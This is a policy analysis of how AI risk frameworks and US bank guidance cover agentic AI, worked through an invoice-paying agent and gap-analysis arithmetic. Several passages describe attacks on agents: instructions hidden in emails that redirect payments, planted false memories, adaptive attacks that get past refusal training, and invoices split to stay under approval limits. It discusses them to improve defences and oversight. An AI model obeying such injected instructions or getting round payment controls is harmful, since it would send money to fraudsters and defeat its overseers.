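It is less clear that the gap between technology and rules keeps growing. Osmond and Jego open their paper with a graph of technology advancing increasingly far ahead of regulation, but they label it a conceptual visualisation. To show that the gap is widening, somebody would have to measure the time between the same two events for several generations of technology.

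### The case for waiting

An early standard can lock in a poor design. Wallsten and Lam argue that if NIST chose one of the competing schemes for agent identity, every other supplier would have to build to that scheme, and the firm behind it would gain a durable advantage. They see the same danger in certification schemes and in any mandatory enforcement layer (software outside the model that blocks forbidden actions).

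The same could happen with isolation, the practice of running an agent where it can't damage other systems. Cognition, the maker of Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines over containers, which separate programs less completely because they share the core of the operating system. If a control required virtual machines, suppliers that use containers would have to rebuild their products even where containers were safe enough, which small firms would find hardest to afford.

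Making the standard voluntary doesn't remove the danger. Wallsten and Lam expect that a published NIST standard would become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and that government buyers and insurers would write it into their requirements. A supplier could still ignore it, but might lose contracts and insurance cover. Barrett and colleagues also thought that courts and insurers might expect companies to show reasonable use of the NIST framework.

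These are predictions, but legislators have already written the NIST framework into a legal duty at least once. Colorado's AI Act required companies that deploy AI to run a risk management programme aligned with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?*. Companies that complied also gained a legal defence. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so such a duty can be reversed, but doing so took new legislation. A bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require federal agencies to use the NIST framework.

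A year's delay may be worthwhile if a bad choice could last for years and next year's evidence will be better. Wallsten and Lam do not go that far. They think the market for agent technology is currently too fragmented for one firm to dictate a standard, and they don't claim that standards will harm competition. They want NIST to weigh the economic effects as it writes.

The main objection to waiting is that organisations deploy agents in the meantime. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating AI, including agents, in banks' ordinary business, such as payments and fraud detection. The examiners have to assess these systems whether or not NIST has finished its controls. Delay also doesn't leave room for better designs, because without public guidance many buyers will accept whatever their vendor ships, and a popular vendor's defaults can entrench a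 design as firmly as a standard can.

The risk of entrenchment is also a good reason to take time over detailed controls, but a poor reason to hold back a list of risks. A control that names a particular identity scheme favours the firm that sells it. A warning that an attacker can use an email to trick an agent into redirecting a payment gives no firm an advantage, and an analyst could turn it into a question for a gap analysis the same day.

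### Which delays can be shortened

The quickest way to shorten the lag is to publish earlier and label the text as unfinished. NIST did this with the Cyber AI Profile, releasing a preliminary draft for comment on its planned direction and content before the first full public draft. This gave organisations something to read sooner, but it added a 45-day comment period, and anyone who built controls on the preliminary text may have to redo them.

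Profiles also save time by letting NIST add material on one technology without reopening the whole framework. The Generative AI Profile came out more than two years before the draft successor. But as profiles accumulate, analysts have more documents to read together. NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so they may be hard to compare, and a new version of the main framework can leave them all with outdated clause references.

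Scheduled revisions allow a document to be updated without a complete overhaul. NIST's attack taxonomy includes the year in its number, and the draft 2026 edition follows one from 2025. Frequent editions take staff time and leave contracts citing old versions. They can also be hard to trace. The 2025 edition was NIST AI 100-2, while the new draft is SP 2400-102, so a search for the old number could miss it.

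AI RMF 1.0 had a schedule too, but a loose one. NIST promised a formal review no later than 2028 and said it would number minor revisions from 1.1. It never issued a minor revision, and the next version was the draft of 2.0, almost four years after the original. A version 1.1 that added a page of agent risks would have needed far less agreement than a new framework, although even a small change would have obliged organisations to check their existing assessments against it.

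## Checking what a framework covers

A framework's age is a poor guide to what it covers. A broadly worded clause from 2023 can apply to a risk that nobody had in mind when writing it, while a document that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out a whole technology. An analyst therefore has to check a framework's text for each risk before using it as the reference document for a gap analysis.

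### Four classes of coverage

The check starts from a list of risks and puts each one in one of four classes.

| Class | Meaning | What it implies for the gap analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Named | A reader who had never heard of the risk would learn about it from the text | The analyst can turn the clause into a question |
| Reached only by a general clause | A clause applies, but only a reader who already knows the risk would notice | The analyst needs another source for the question |
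| Absent | No clause applies, apart from catch-alls about unknown risks | The risk needs a row of its own |
| Expressly excluded | The publisher states that the risk or the technology is out of scope | The organisation needs a different reference document |

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write the risk as one sentence with a cause, an action by the agent and a harm. "An attacker puts instructions in an email, the agent follows them, and the company pays the wrong account" is specific enough. "Security risk" isn't, because it would match almost any document.
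2. Read the scope section, the definitions and the footnotes for exclusions. If the publisher has excluded the whole technology, every risk on the list goes in the fourth class and the check is over.
3. Search the text for the risk's usual name and for older terms, then read the clauses in full. A search alone will miss a clause that describes the risk in other words.
4. Show each promising clause to a colleague who doesn't know the risk, and ask what they would check. If they come up with the risk, the clause names it. If they don't, ask somebody who knows the risk whether it belongs under that clause. A yes means "general clause" and a no means "absent".
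5. Record the clause number, the words that decided the matter and the reason. A second person should classify the same risks independently. Where the two disagree, record both answers and use the lower class.

Step 4 needs a rule about catch-all clauses, such as Measure 3.1 and Manage 2.3 in AI RMF 1.0, which address unanticipated and unknown risks. If these clauses counted, no risk could be absent from the framework, and the third class would be useless. A clause should count only if it mentions something particular to the risk, such as a component, an action or a property of the system. An organisation that applies Measure 3.1 carefully may well discover a risk that the framework doesn't specifically mention, but it will do so through its own work.

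Framework coverage is the share of a system's risks that the framework names. Risks that fall only under a general clause don't count towards it, but they are worth reporting next to that figure, because the clause at least gives the analyst somewhere to record them.

### Six agent risks in AI RMF 1.0

All six risks in this example depend on things agents do that simpler systems mostly don't. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that memory, tools and contact with other agents allow attacks with no direct equivalent in a model that takes one input and returns one output.

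The first risk, shown in the invoice example, is that instructions hidden in an email or web page steer the agent. The second is excessive permissions. The invoice agent could change a supplier's bank details, although it needs only read access to look up an unpaid invoice. The third is delegation, when an agent hands part of its task, and some of its authority, to another agent.

The fourth risk is corrupted memory. Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a false note can affect an unrelated task weeks later. Chu reports that one published technique for planting such notes had an injection success rate of 98.2%. The fifth is an irreversible action, such as paying a fraudster or deleting a database that has no backup. The last is a failure that spreads because one agent's wrong output becomes another agent's input.

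Here is how the six come out against the text that NIST published in January 2023.

| Risk | Closest text | Class | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience | General clause | That ordinary text in an email can act as an instruction |
| Excessive permissions | Map 4.2, on internal risk controls for a system's components | General clause | Which tools and data the agent can reach, and whether its task needs them |
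| Delegation between agents | Govern 3.2, on roles in "human-AI configurations" | Absent | How authority passes from one AI system to another |
| Corrupted memory | Measure 2.7, and Measure 2.4 on monitoring in production | General clause | Notes that the agent stores and reuses after deployment |
| Irreversible actions | Measure 2.6, on failing safely, and Manage 2.4, on deactivating a system | General clause | Any distinction between actions that people can undo and those they can't |
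| Failures that spread between agents | Measure 2.7, and Govern 6.2 on failures in third-party AI systems | General clause | Chains in which agents act on each other's output |

Several of these judgments were close. The framework's discussion of security mentions "adversarial examples", which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them, typically a photograph with a few changed pixels. A colleague who knew only that term might test the invoice agent with distorted scans, but would probably not send it an email containing instructions. The same passage mentions data poisoning, which usually means tampering with a model's training data. The term doesn't quite fit corrupted memory, a related problem, because an agent's notes are not training data.

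The passage also refers to preventing "unauthorized access and use". That doesn't help much with excessive permissions, because the invoice agent had authorisation to change the bank details, and the mistake was granting it.

Manage 2.4 provides for switching off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, but switching off an agent after it has paid a fraudster won't recover the money. Measure 2.6 comes closer to covering irreversible actions, because an analyst already thinking about payments could read "fail safely" as a reason to hold large ones for approval.

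Delegation is the only one of the six risks that seems to be absent. Govern 3.2 concerns how work is divided between people and AI systems, but no subcategory covers how authority is divided among AI systems. If the second agent belongs to a supplier, though, Map 4.2 applies to it as a third-party technology, and delegation's class rises to "general clause". The executive summary lists a system's "interactions with other AI systems" among the sources of risk, but an analyst who works only from the Core's tables would miss this.

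Of the six risks, therefore, none is named, five are reached by a general clause, one is absent and none is excluded, so the framework's coverage is zero out of six. A more generous reader could count adversarial examples as naming the first risk and data poisoning as naming the fourth, which would raise coverage to two out of six, or 33%. A higher score would be hard to reach without counting the general clauses.

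The figure applies only to these six risks. The invoice agent also handles personal data, and Measure 2.10 explicitly names privacy risk. A full list of the agent's risks would include several like this, so coverage would be higher.

### Whether the main frameworks mention agents

Critics often say that the leading frameworks never mention agents. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that a search for "agent" or "agentic" returns no results in AI RMF 1.0, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. Its article first appeared on the site of Zenity, which sells security products for agents.

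The claim is correct for AI RMF 1.0, where the closest word is "agency". But Resilient Cyber also says that the three documents don't acknowledge AI that takes actions or makes decisions, which is wrong about the NIST text. The framework's definition of an AI system already covers agents, and NIST wrote in an appendix that AI systems "can autonomously make decisions" and that arrangements of people and AI range from fully autonomous to fully manual.

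The claim is harder to confirm for the other two documents. ISO sells its standard, so fewer people can repeat the search. Osmond and Jego noted that the EU AI Act has no separate definition, which fits the claim but doesn't prove it, since a law can mention something without defining it. The Act is free online, so anyone who plans to repeat the claim in a report should run the search first.

Searching for the word "agent" is a poor test of a framework's coverage. A framework could define the term and use it throughout but contain nothing about corrupted memory, or it could describe that risk exactly but call the system "autonomous software". The search can indicate a document's age and vocabulary, but how each risk is classified depends on what the clauses cover.

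### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act applies to agents through its general definition of an AI system. Article 3 covers machine-based systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The invoice agent easily fits this definition. The dispute is over whether the resulting duties suit an agent.

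Osmond and Jego make three objections. The first concerns intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", on which much of the Act depends. An agent works out its own route to a goal, so they think its developer can't foresee the steps. This seems overstated. The developer of a payment agent can't predict which emails it will open, but can easily foresee that it might pay the wrong account, and foreseeing a type of harm is usually enough to plan a safeguard.

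Their second objection is that the Act treats autonomy as a matter of degree. They argue that the important change is structural, from a model that answers once to one that runs in a loop. The loop does matter, but so does how much of it a person has to approve.

The third and most practical objection concerns how the Act divides responsibility between a provider, who develops a system, and a deployer, who uses it. Suppose a company takes a freely available language model, builds a loop around it and connects it to a live database. Osmond and Jego say that the company has fundamentally changed what the system can do, and that the Act gives no clear way to assign liability for the result. Article 25 answers part of this, because a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but it doesn't help when the new purpose isn't high-risk.

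That limit probably matters more for ordinary businesses than any of the three objections. The Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk purpose, so most of its duties wouldn't apply to the invoice agent, even if the company let it spend millions. An analyst who uses the Act as the reference document should check the agent's tier before reading the clauses about risk management, which may not apply.

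### The exclusion of agents from US bank guidance

The clearest case of an explicit exclusion comes from US banking. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will rely on a model that is wrong or use it wrongly. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' models turned out to have badly underestimated how much losses would coincide. Under the guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and ongoing monitoring.

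On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew an examiners' booklet, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance covers quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. Generative and agentic AI models are "not within the scope of this guidance" because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

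The OCC (2026) described the change as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden on banks, and the American Bankers Association welcomed it. The American Banker opinion article accepts that the 2011 guidance was a poor fit for language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing careful deployment, but it criticizes the agencies for withdrawing the guidance for these systems without replacing it.

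The new guidance is fairly light even for the systems that stayed in scope. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

If a bank was already using an agent to release payments, an analyst could have argued on 16 April that the general wording of the 2011 guidance covered it. A day later the agent was expressly excluded, although it had not changed. Any gap analysis the bank had based on the 2011 guidance could no longer rely on that document.

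The exclusion lasted 201 days before the OCC issued anything that covered agents. In April the agencies promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". In May the OCC warned in its twice-yearly risk report that AI was transforming cyber threats to banks. The law firm Goodwin took the report as a sign that guidance was coming (*OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon*, 2026).

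Supervision continued in the meantime. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches (ways to shut a system down at once) in routine examinations, as the article in American Banker had predicted. Examiners can always ask whether a bank is being run safely and soundly, so a bank would still have to explain how it tested its agents, who challenged the results and which named person was responsible for each agent.

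Banks could answer those questions using their ordinary rules on procurement, record-keeping, compliance and internal audit, though none were written for agents. They could also keep using the withdrawn 2011 guidance voluntarily. A practitioner's playbook, *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, recommends this for generative AI and suggests that firms document that they are applying the 2011 principles until something more specific appears. This was a reasonable stopgap, but the 2011 guidance deals with models one at a time, as the American Banker article points out, and agents in a single business process may pass mistakes to each other.

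The OCC issued its framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. According to a footnote, it is mainly for generative or agentic models, while the April principles apply to models that are neither. The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the framework's components. Before deploying an agent, a bank may document what the agent is for, what it is not for, who can start it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to step in. To classify the risk, the bank may consider how serious the agent's decisions are, whether anyone can reverse them, how wide its permissions are, and what other systems depend on it.

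The framework distinguishes oversight by a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from oversight by a human "on the loop", who watches the agent work and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on how severe and reversible the consequences are and on how many actions the agent takes. Under cybersecurity, examiners may treat an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could get in. The resilience section also covers outside agents that deal with the bank through its channels, such as a customer's shopping agent.

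Controls can become stricter as the possible damage grows, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Osmond and Jego made nearly the same point in March about a small, old model with write access to a database.

Of the six risks, the OCC framework names at least two that AI RMF 1.0 covers only generally: excessive permissions and irreversible actions. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework sets no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bank doing a gap analysis can still use the framework to learn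 what examiners are likely to ask, but should not describe the result as a measure of compliance.

The banking case also shows one advantage of expressly excluding a topic over not mentioning it. Every bank that read the April bulletin knew from the first day that it needed another source for its agents. AI RMF 1.0 contains no such warning about delegation between agents.

### Studies that compare many documents

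Two projects have measured coverage across a large set of documents. The larger is a collaboration between researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and it uses AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, standards and other documents about AI. The pilot study, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery et al., 2025), used a language model to compare more than 950 documents with MIT's list of AI risks. An April 2026 update raised the number to about 1,000.

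Multi-agent risks were among the least covered in both rounds. In the current results from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, fewer documents cover them than any other category except AI welfare and rights. Economic and cultural devaluation, concentration of power and environmental harm are also among the least covered. Security attacks, privacy, transparency and lack of capability or robustness are among the most covered.

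The reliability of these results depends on the model that classified the documents. According to CSET, the researchers selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents, well under 1% of the total, are enough to pick the best of five models but too few to estimate an error rate for the whole archive. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, a systematic validation study is still under way, and the team uses spot checks to find misclassified documents.

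The researchers have already found two faults in the model. It tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text only contains governance language. It also misunderstood the category "governance failure", which came out as one of the most covered categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to use that result.

If the model is too generous and still finds few documents that cover multi-agent risks, the true number is probably lower, which makes the finding somewhat more believable. But the model could also miss coverage, because an older text might describe the problem in words that the model didn't connect with agents.

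A low count also has more than one explanation. Most of the archive is proposed US government documents, the majority of them federal, and many were never meant to deal with agents. Risk cataloguers were also not far ahead of framework writers. MIT's list had no category for multi-agent risks when it first came out in August 2024, though it had one by the October 2025 pilot.

The second project is much smaller but examines each document more closely. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, frameworks, declarations and company policies against 29 types of risk. A document gets 0 if it omits the risk, 1 if it mentions it, 2 if it has some provisions against it and 3 if it also has a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

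| Group of risks | Average score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and knowledge | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

Only 2% of the scores were 3, nearly all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. No company policy scored a 3 on anything, but some scored higher than the law on technical safety. Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act.

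The low average partly reflects how many of the 21 documents are voluntary, since a voluntary framework such as NIST's has no means of enforcement and can hardly score above 2. Franklin also scored what the documents require and gave aspirational language a 1 at most, which lowers the scores for general wording. Another scorer could reasonably reach higher numbers. The scores and the excerpts behind them are public, so readers can check them.

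The most useful result for agents, which the table can't show, is Franklin's observation that autonomous agents don't fit any of the 29 types of risk. The study could not have measured a gap of any size on agents, because a comparison can only find gaps for risks on its list. The four-class check has the same limit. An analyst whose list omits corrupted memory won't discover that AI RMF 1.0 lacks it, so the list has to come from another source, such as a taxonomy of attacks or the agents themselves.

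Research on agents has some of the same gaps. Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes to work. Slow or dormant attacks on groups of agents, their suppliers and their governance made up only 9 of 144 entries, or about 6%, although Chu rates them among the most severe. One person did all the sorting, so the exact share is uncertain, but someone drafting a clause on failures that spread between agents has relatively little to cite.

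### Whether general wording is enough

Five of the six risks fell under a general clause, so the analysis depends heavily on how useful such clauses are. NIST designed the framework "to address new risks as they emerge", and there is a reasonable case that it can. Under Map 5.1, organisations should estimate the likelihood and size of impacts using public incident reports, among other evidence. A company that reads incident reports about agents will eventually come across hidden instructions, whether or not NIST names them.

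The weakness in this argument is that Map 5.1 applies to "each identified impact", and the framework leaves the organisation to identify those impacts. A company with a security team that follows research on agents will probably manage this. An accounts department that bought its agent from a vendor may not, and it is the sort of organisation that most needs a framework.

General wording also lets weak evidence satisfy a framework. NIST's request for information on agent security drew more than 80 substantive replies. Wallsten and Lam found broad agreement among them that hidden instructions are the main threat and that training a model to refuse them is not enough. Two filings cite research in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them more than 90% of the time. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others want at least one fixed barrier outside the model, such as a program that blocks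 payments to new accounts whatever the model outputs. A company could evaluate its model's refusals, document the result and satisfy Measure 2.7 without any such barrier.

Wallsten and Lam report that almost all the commenters wanted NIST to extend its existing frameworks rather than start again. They give no exact count but name Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, CSET and two trade associations as examples. These commenters wanted NIST to add profiles and control overlays for agents to AI RMF 1.0, its catalogue of security controls and its other frameworks. The most frequent specific requests included verifiable identities for agents, the narrowest permissions that a task allows, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and human review that increases with the stakes.

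Many of the commenters have an interest in this outcome. A company that has spent three years matching its policies to AI RMF 1.0 would not want to repeat that work for a new framework, and several commenters sell products that an extended framework would call for. They may still be right, and CSET, a research centre, took the same view.

Osmond and Jego disagree, calling the framework "structurally inadequate" for auditing agents, mainly because it relies on testing and validation. In their account, such tests compare a fixed output with a known correct answer. An agent may take a different series of steps each time it runs, so there is no single output to compare.

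This accurately describes one kind of test, but not the whole framework. The Core also covers monitoring in production (Measure 2.4), deactivation (Manage 2.4) and override and recovery after deployment (Manage 4.1). Testers can also deal with variable behaviour by running the agent many times and counting bad outcomes. If the invoice agent receives 200 fraudulent emails in a test copy of the system and changes the bank details after 14 of them, its failure rate is 7%, whatever steps it took in between. Like tests of any other software, such a test would miss rare failures and attacks that nobody thought to include.

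Commenters who ask for an agent profile are conceding that the present text isn't enough for agents, which is most of what the critics say. The two sides still disagree about whether the framework's structure can accommodate the missing material. It seems that it can for at least five of the six risks, because a suitable clause already exists and a profile could add the detail, as NIST did for generative AI. Delegation is harder because NIST would have to extend Govern 3.2, which covers people working with AI systems, to AI systems alone, or write a new subcategory.

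An experiment could settle more of this than further argument about the text. A researcher could give Measure 2.7 and a description of the invoice agent to twenty analysts who have not worked with agents, then count how many write a question about instructions hidden in an email. If eighteen do, the general wording is enough for that risk, but if only three do, NIST needs to name the risk explicitly.

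## How the lag distorts the result of a gap analysis

A company's score in a gap analysis can overstate its protection, and how far it does so depends mainly on framework coverage.

### Three sets of risks

An ordinary gap analysis checks whether the organisation's risk programme controls each risk that the framework names. It therefore cannot find a risk that the system carries but the framework does not name.

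If |F| stands for the number of risks in F, and likewise for the other sets, three ratios describe the situation:

- reported score = |P| ÷ |F|
- framework coverage = |F| ÷ |R|
- true coverage = |P| ÷ |R|

Suppose that P lies within F and F lies within R. In other words, the framework names every risk that the programme controls, and the system carries every risk that the framework names. Multiplying the first two ratios then cancels |F|:

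true coverage = reported score × framework coverage

The score can't exceed 100%, so true coverage can't exceed framework coverage. A company that closes every gap on its list has reached that limit and can raise its true coverage further only by working on risks outside the list.

Real programmes rarely fit both assumptions. For example, AI RMF 1.0 names the environmental impact of training a model, a risk that doesn't apply to a company that buys its model from a vendor. An analyst should remove such risks from F before calculating coverage. A programme may also control risks that the framework doesn't name. The finance department may already require staff to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, for instance. True coverage is then higher than the formula's result by the number of these extra risks divided by |R|.

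The following example uses invented numbers. The company's invoice agent reads supplier invoices, edits supplier records and pays up to $10,000 without approval. It poses 40 risks. The framework lists 26 of them, and the programme controls 24 of those 26. Each risk counts as either controlled or uncontrolled.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 24 ÷ 26 | 92% |
| Framework coverage | 26 ÷ 40 | 65% |
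| True coverage | 24 ÷ 40 | 60% |

The gap report lists two shortfalls, but the agent has 16 uncontrolled risks, so the report omits 14 of them. If the company fixes both listed shortfalls, its score rises to 100%, but its true coverage rises to only 65%. In practice, nobody knows |R| exactly, so an analyst would have to estimate it.

Now suppose the company switches to a newer document that names 36 of the 40 risks. With the same 24 controls, its score is 24 ÷ 36, or 67%. Directors who see the score fall from 92% one year to 67% the next will probably conclude that the controls got worse, although only the document changed. Scores are comparable over time only when the reference document stays the same, and a company's score will usually drop at first when it moves to a better document.

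### When the unmapped risks are severe

A simple count treats a misspelt supplier name and a stolen payment as equal. To correct for this, the company could give each minor risk a weight of 1, each serious risk 3 and each severe risk 10. Suppose that the 40 risks fall out like this:

| Group | Minor | Serious | Severe | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named and controlled | 18 | 6 | 0 | 36 |
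| Named but not controlled | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unmapped | 9 | 1 | 4 | 52 |
| All risks | 29 | 7 | 4 | 90 |

The weighted score is 36 ÷ 38, or 95%, slightly higher than before. Weighted true coverage is 36 ÷ 90, or 40%. The difference between the two comes mostly from four unmapped risks. An email could redirect a supplier's payments, or the agent could add a fictitious supplier and pay it. A fraudster could split one large false bill into ten invoices of $9,900, each below the approval limit. A false note in the agent's memory could misdirect every later payment to a supplier.

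The result depends on the weights. If a severe risk counts for 5 instead of 10, true coverage is 51%. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) found no formal method for quantifying risk in AI RMF 1.0, so an analyst has to get the weights from elsewhere. It proposes multiplying likelihood by impact and then applying an exponential function, which makes the worst risks count for more than their proportional share. This is more refined than a three-step scale, but someone still has to estimate the likelihood and impact. Fixing the weights before scoring, and reporting the unweighted figure too, makes it harder to choose weights that make coverage look better.

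Weighting can also raise the coverage figure. If the four severe risks were among the controlled ones and four minor risks were unmapped instead, weighted true coverage would be 72 ÷ 90, or 80%. With agents, though, there is some reason to expect the severe risks to be among the unmapped ones. Much of the severity here comes from the agent's power to move money, and few of the systems NIST considered in 2023 had that power.

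### Five ways the error enters an analysis

When a framework omits a risk, framework coverage falls, and the formula accounts for that. Four other errors are harder to catch because they put wrong numbers into the formula.

The simplest distortion is omission. AI RMF 1.0 doesn't cover delegation between agents, so if the invoice agent asks a supplier's agent to confirm a new bank account, no row of the analysis covers what the supplier's agent may decide. The gap report won't show this omission, but the company's incident tickets, its insurer's questionnaire or its own risk register may contain entries that match no clause. Another warning sign is that the analyst has added no rows beyond the framework's clauses. The analyst can correct the omission by giving each extra risk its own row, marking it "no clause", scoring it like the others, and printing framework coverage beside the overall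 score.

The score for a general clause can be misleading when the evidence for it concerns an older system. Suppose that in 2024 the company tested its customer-service chatbot for insults and leaked personal data, and the analyst filed the results under Measure 2.7, on security. When the invoice agent went live in March 2026, that row already had a score of 3, so nobody reopened it. The test may have been good, but it involved no tool calls, so it can't show whether an email could cause the agent to redirect a payment.

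This error is easy to spot once somebody opens the evidence, because the test report predates the agent, names another product, and records sentences instead of actions. To prevent it, the company can require every piece of evidence to identify the system, its version and the tools it had during the test. NIST's framework supports this requirement, since under Measure 2.3 NIST asks for performance "demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". If six of the company's 24 controls rest on chatbot evidence alone, its score falls from 92% to 69%, and true coverage from 60% to 45%.

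Sometimes the analyst assesses the model when the risk lies in what the company has attached to it. An agent is a model plus what NIST, NSA and CISA call "scaffolding software". Osmond and Jego locate an agent's autonomy in its standing instructions, its permissions, the isolation around it and the code that runs the loop. The customer sets many of these, so a vendor's safety report on the model can't cover them. An agent that only searches a ledger and one that makes payments from it could run on the same model, and the vendor would supply the same report for both.

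The wording of AI RMF 1.0 makes this mistake a little easier. Map 2.1 covers the methods a system uses and gives "classifiers, generative models, recommenders" as examples. An analyst can therefore satisfy it by writing "generative model", without mentioning the payment system. Map 4 does call for risks to be mapped across all components, including third-party software, so a careful reader would catch the mistake. In the documents, the error appears as an inventory that gives a model's name but no tools, accounts or spending limits, alongside a folder of benchmark results. The analyst can correct this by assessing and testing the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions.

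Osmond and Jego go further and hold the developer's access controls responsible if an agent reads personal data it doesn't need. That is often right, but an agent can also misuse access its task requires. For example, the invoice agent needs the power to pay, so tests of how the model responds to a fraudulent email still matter.

An assessment can also be accurate on the day it is finished and wrong a month later. Govern 1.5 lets each organisation decide how often to review its risk management. If a company reviews its agent once a year and changes it every week, the assessment is on average 26 changes out of date. Colorado's original AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) set a stricter rule for high-risk systems, requiring an impact assessment at least once a year and another within 90 days of any intentional and substantial modification. A company that changes its agent every week could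 still make about a dozen more changes in those 90 days.

Most weekly changes are trivial, but a one-line edit to a settings file may raise the agent's payment limit from $1,000 to $10,000. An auditor can find an outdated assessment by comparing its version and date with the agent's change log. If the assessment gives no version, the auditor can't make this comparison, and the missing version is itself a finding. The company can correct this by recording the exact configuration it assessed and treating the affected rows as expired when the model, tools, permissions or limits change.

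Finally, keyword matching can miss documents that use new vocabulary. NIST's abstract for its November 2026 draft on attacks refers to "SI systems" and contains neither "artificial intelligence" nor "agent". The draft's keywords include "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot", but not "super intelligence" or "agent". Yet in its announcement, NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems" and mentions a new index of such attacks. An analyst who searched the abstracts or keywords for "AI agent" would miss one of the most relevant documents NIST has published.

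Matching by words can also produce false agreement, especially in a crosswalk, a table that pairs the clauses of one framework with those of another. Dhiman considers the crosswalks now in common use incomplete and in places misleading. Map 3.5 and Article 14 of the EU AI Act both use the phrase "human oversight". Map 3.5 requires a documented process, which could be a policy for the whole organisation. Article 14 applies to each high-risk system, and in one of Dhiman's examples the company meets it through the design of a particular hospital tool. Software that pairs the two clauses because they share a phrase could count the general policy as evidence for both.

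Suspicious crosswalks tend to have one-to-one matches, identical scores on both sides and no record of who read the clauses. Dhiman points out that the real relationship between clauses is many-to-many. It is better to search under both old and new terms and have a person read both clauses before copying a score across.

### Why organisations stay with the named framework

An organisation that knows all this may still prefer the old framework, because its customers ask for it by name and its directors want to compare this year's score with last year's. The analyst also has a reason to prefer it. In the invented example, adding the 14 unmapped risks would lower the score from 92% to 60%, and the analyst would have to explain why the more thorough analysis scored worse.

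The law can add to these pressures. Colorado's original Act gave a company facing an action by the attorney general a defence if it could prove two things. The first was that it had discovered and cured the violation itself, through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. The second was that it otherwise complied with the latest versions of the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised framework at least as strict.

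Colorado has since removed that incentive. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, with duties for developers starting on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The new law has no such defence and no longer requires a risk-management programme or annual impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Until 2030, the attorney general must instead give companies 60 days' notice and a chance to fix the violation, if it can be fixed.

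Texas offers a similar benefit. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant is not liable for a violation it finds through internal review if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that can't be cured, so this protection could be worth a lot. But the Profile dates from July 2024, six months before OpenAI released Operator. A cautious lawyer might still advise measuring against it, because the statute names it and a court might not accept a newer list of agent risks as a "risk management framework".

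These laws give companies a good reason to keep the named framework as one reference document, but not to use it alone. Neither statute penalises a company for assessing extra risks. In Texas, a company that finds a violation through adversarial testing can use the defence without following a framework, and such testing can uncover risks that no framework lists. The protection is also narrow, and would not help a company recover money that its agent had sent to a fraudster. Colorado's Act dealt with discrimination in important decisions about consumers, and the Texas defence applies only to violations of the Texas statute, which prohibits practices such as intentional discrimination.

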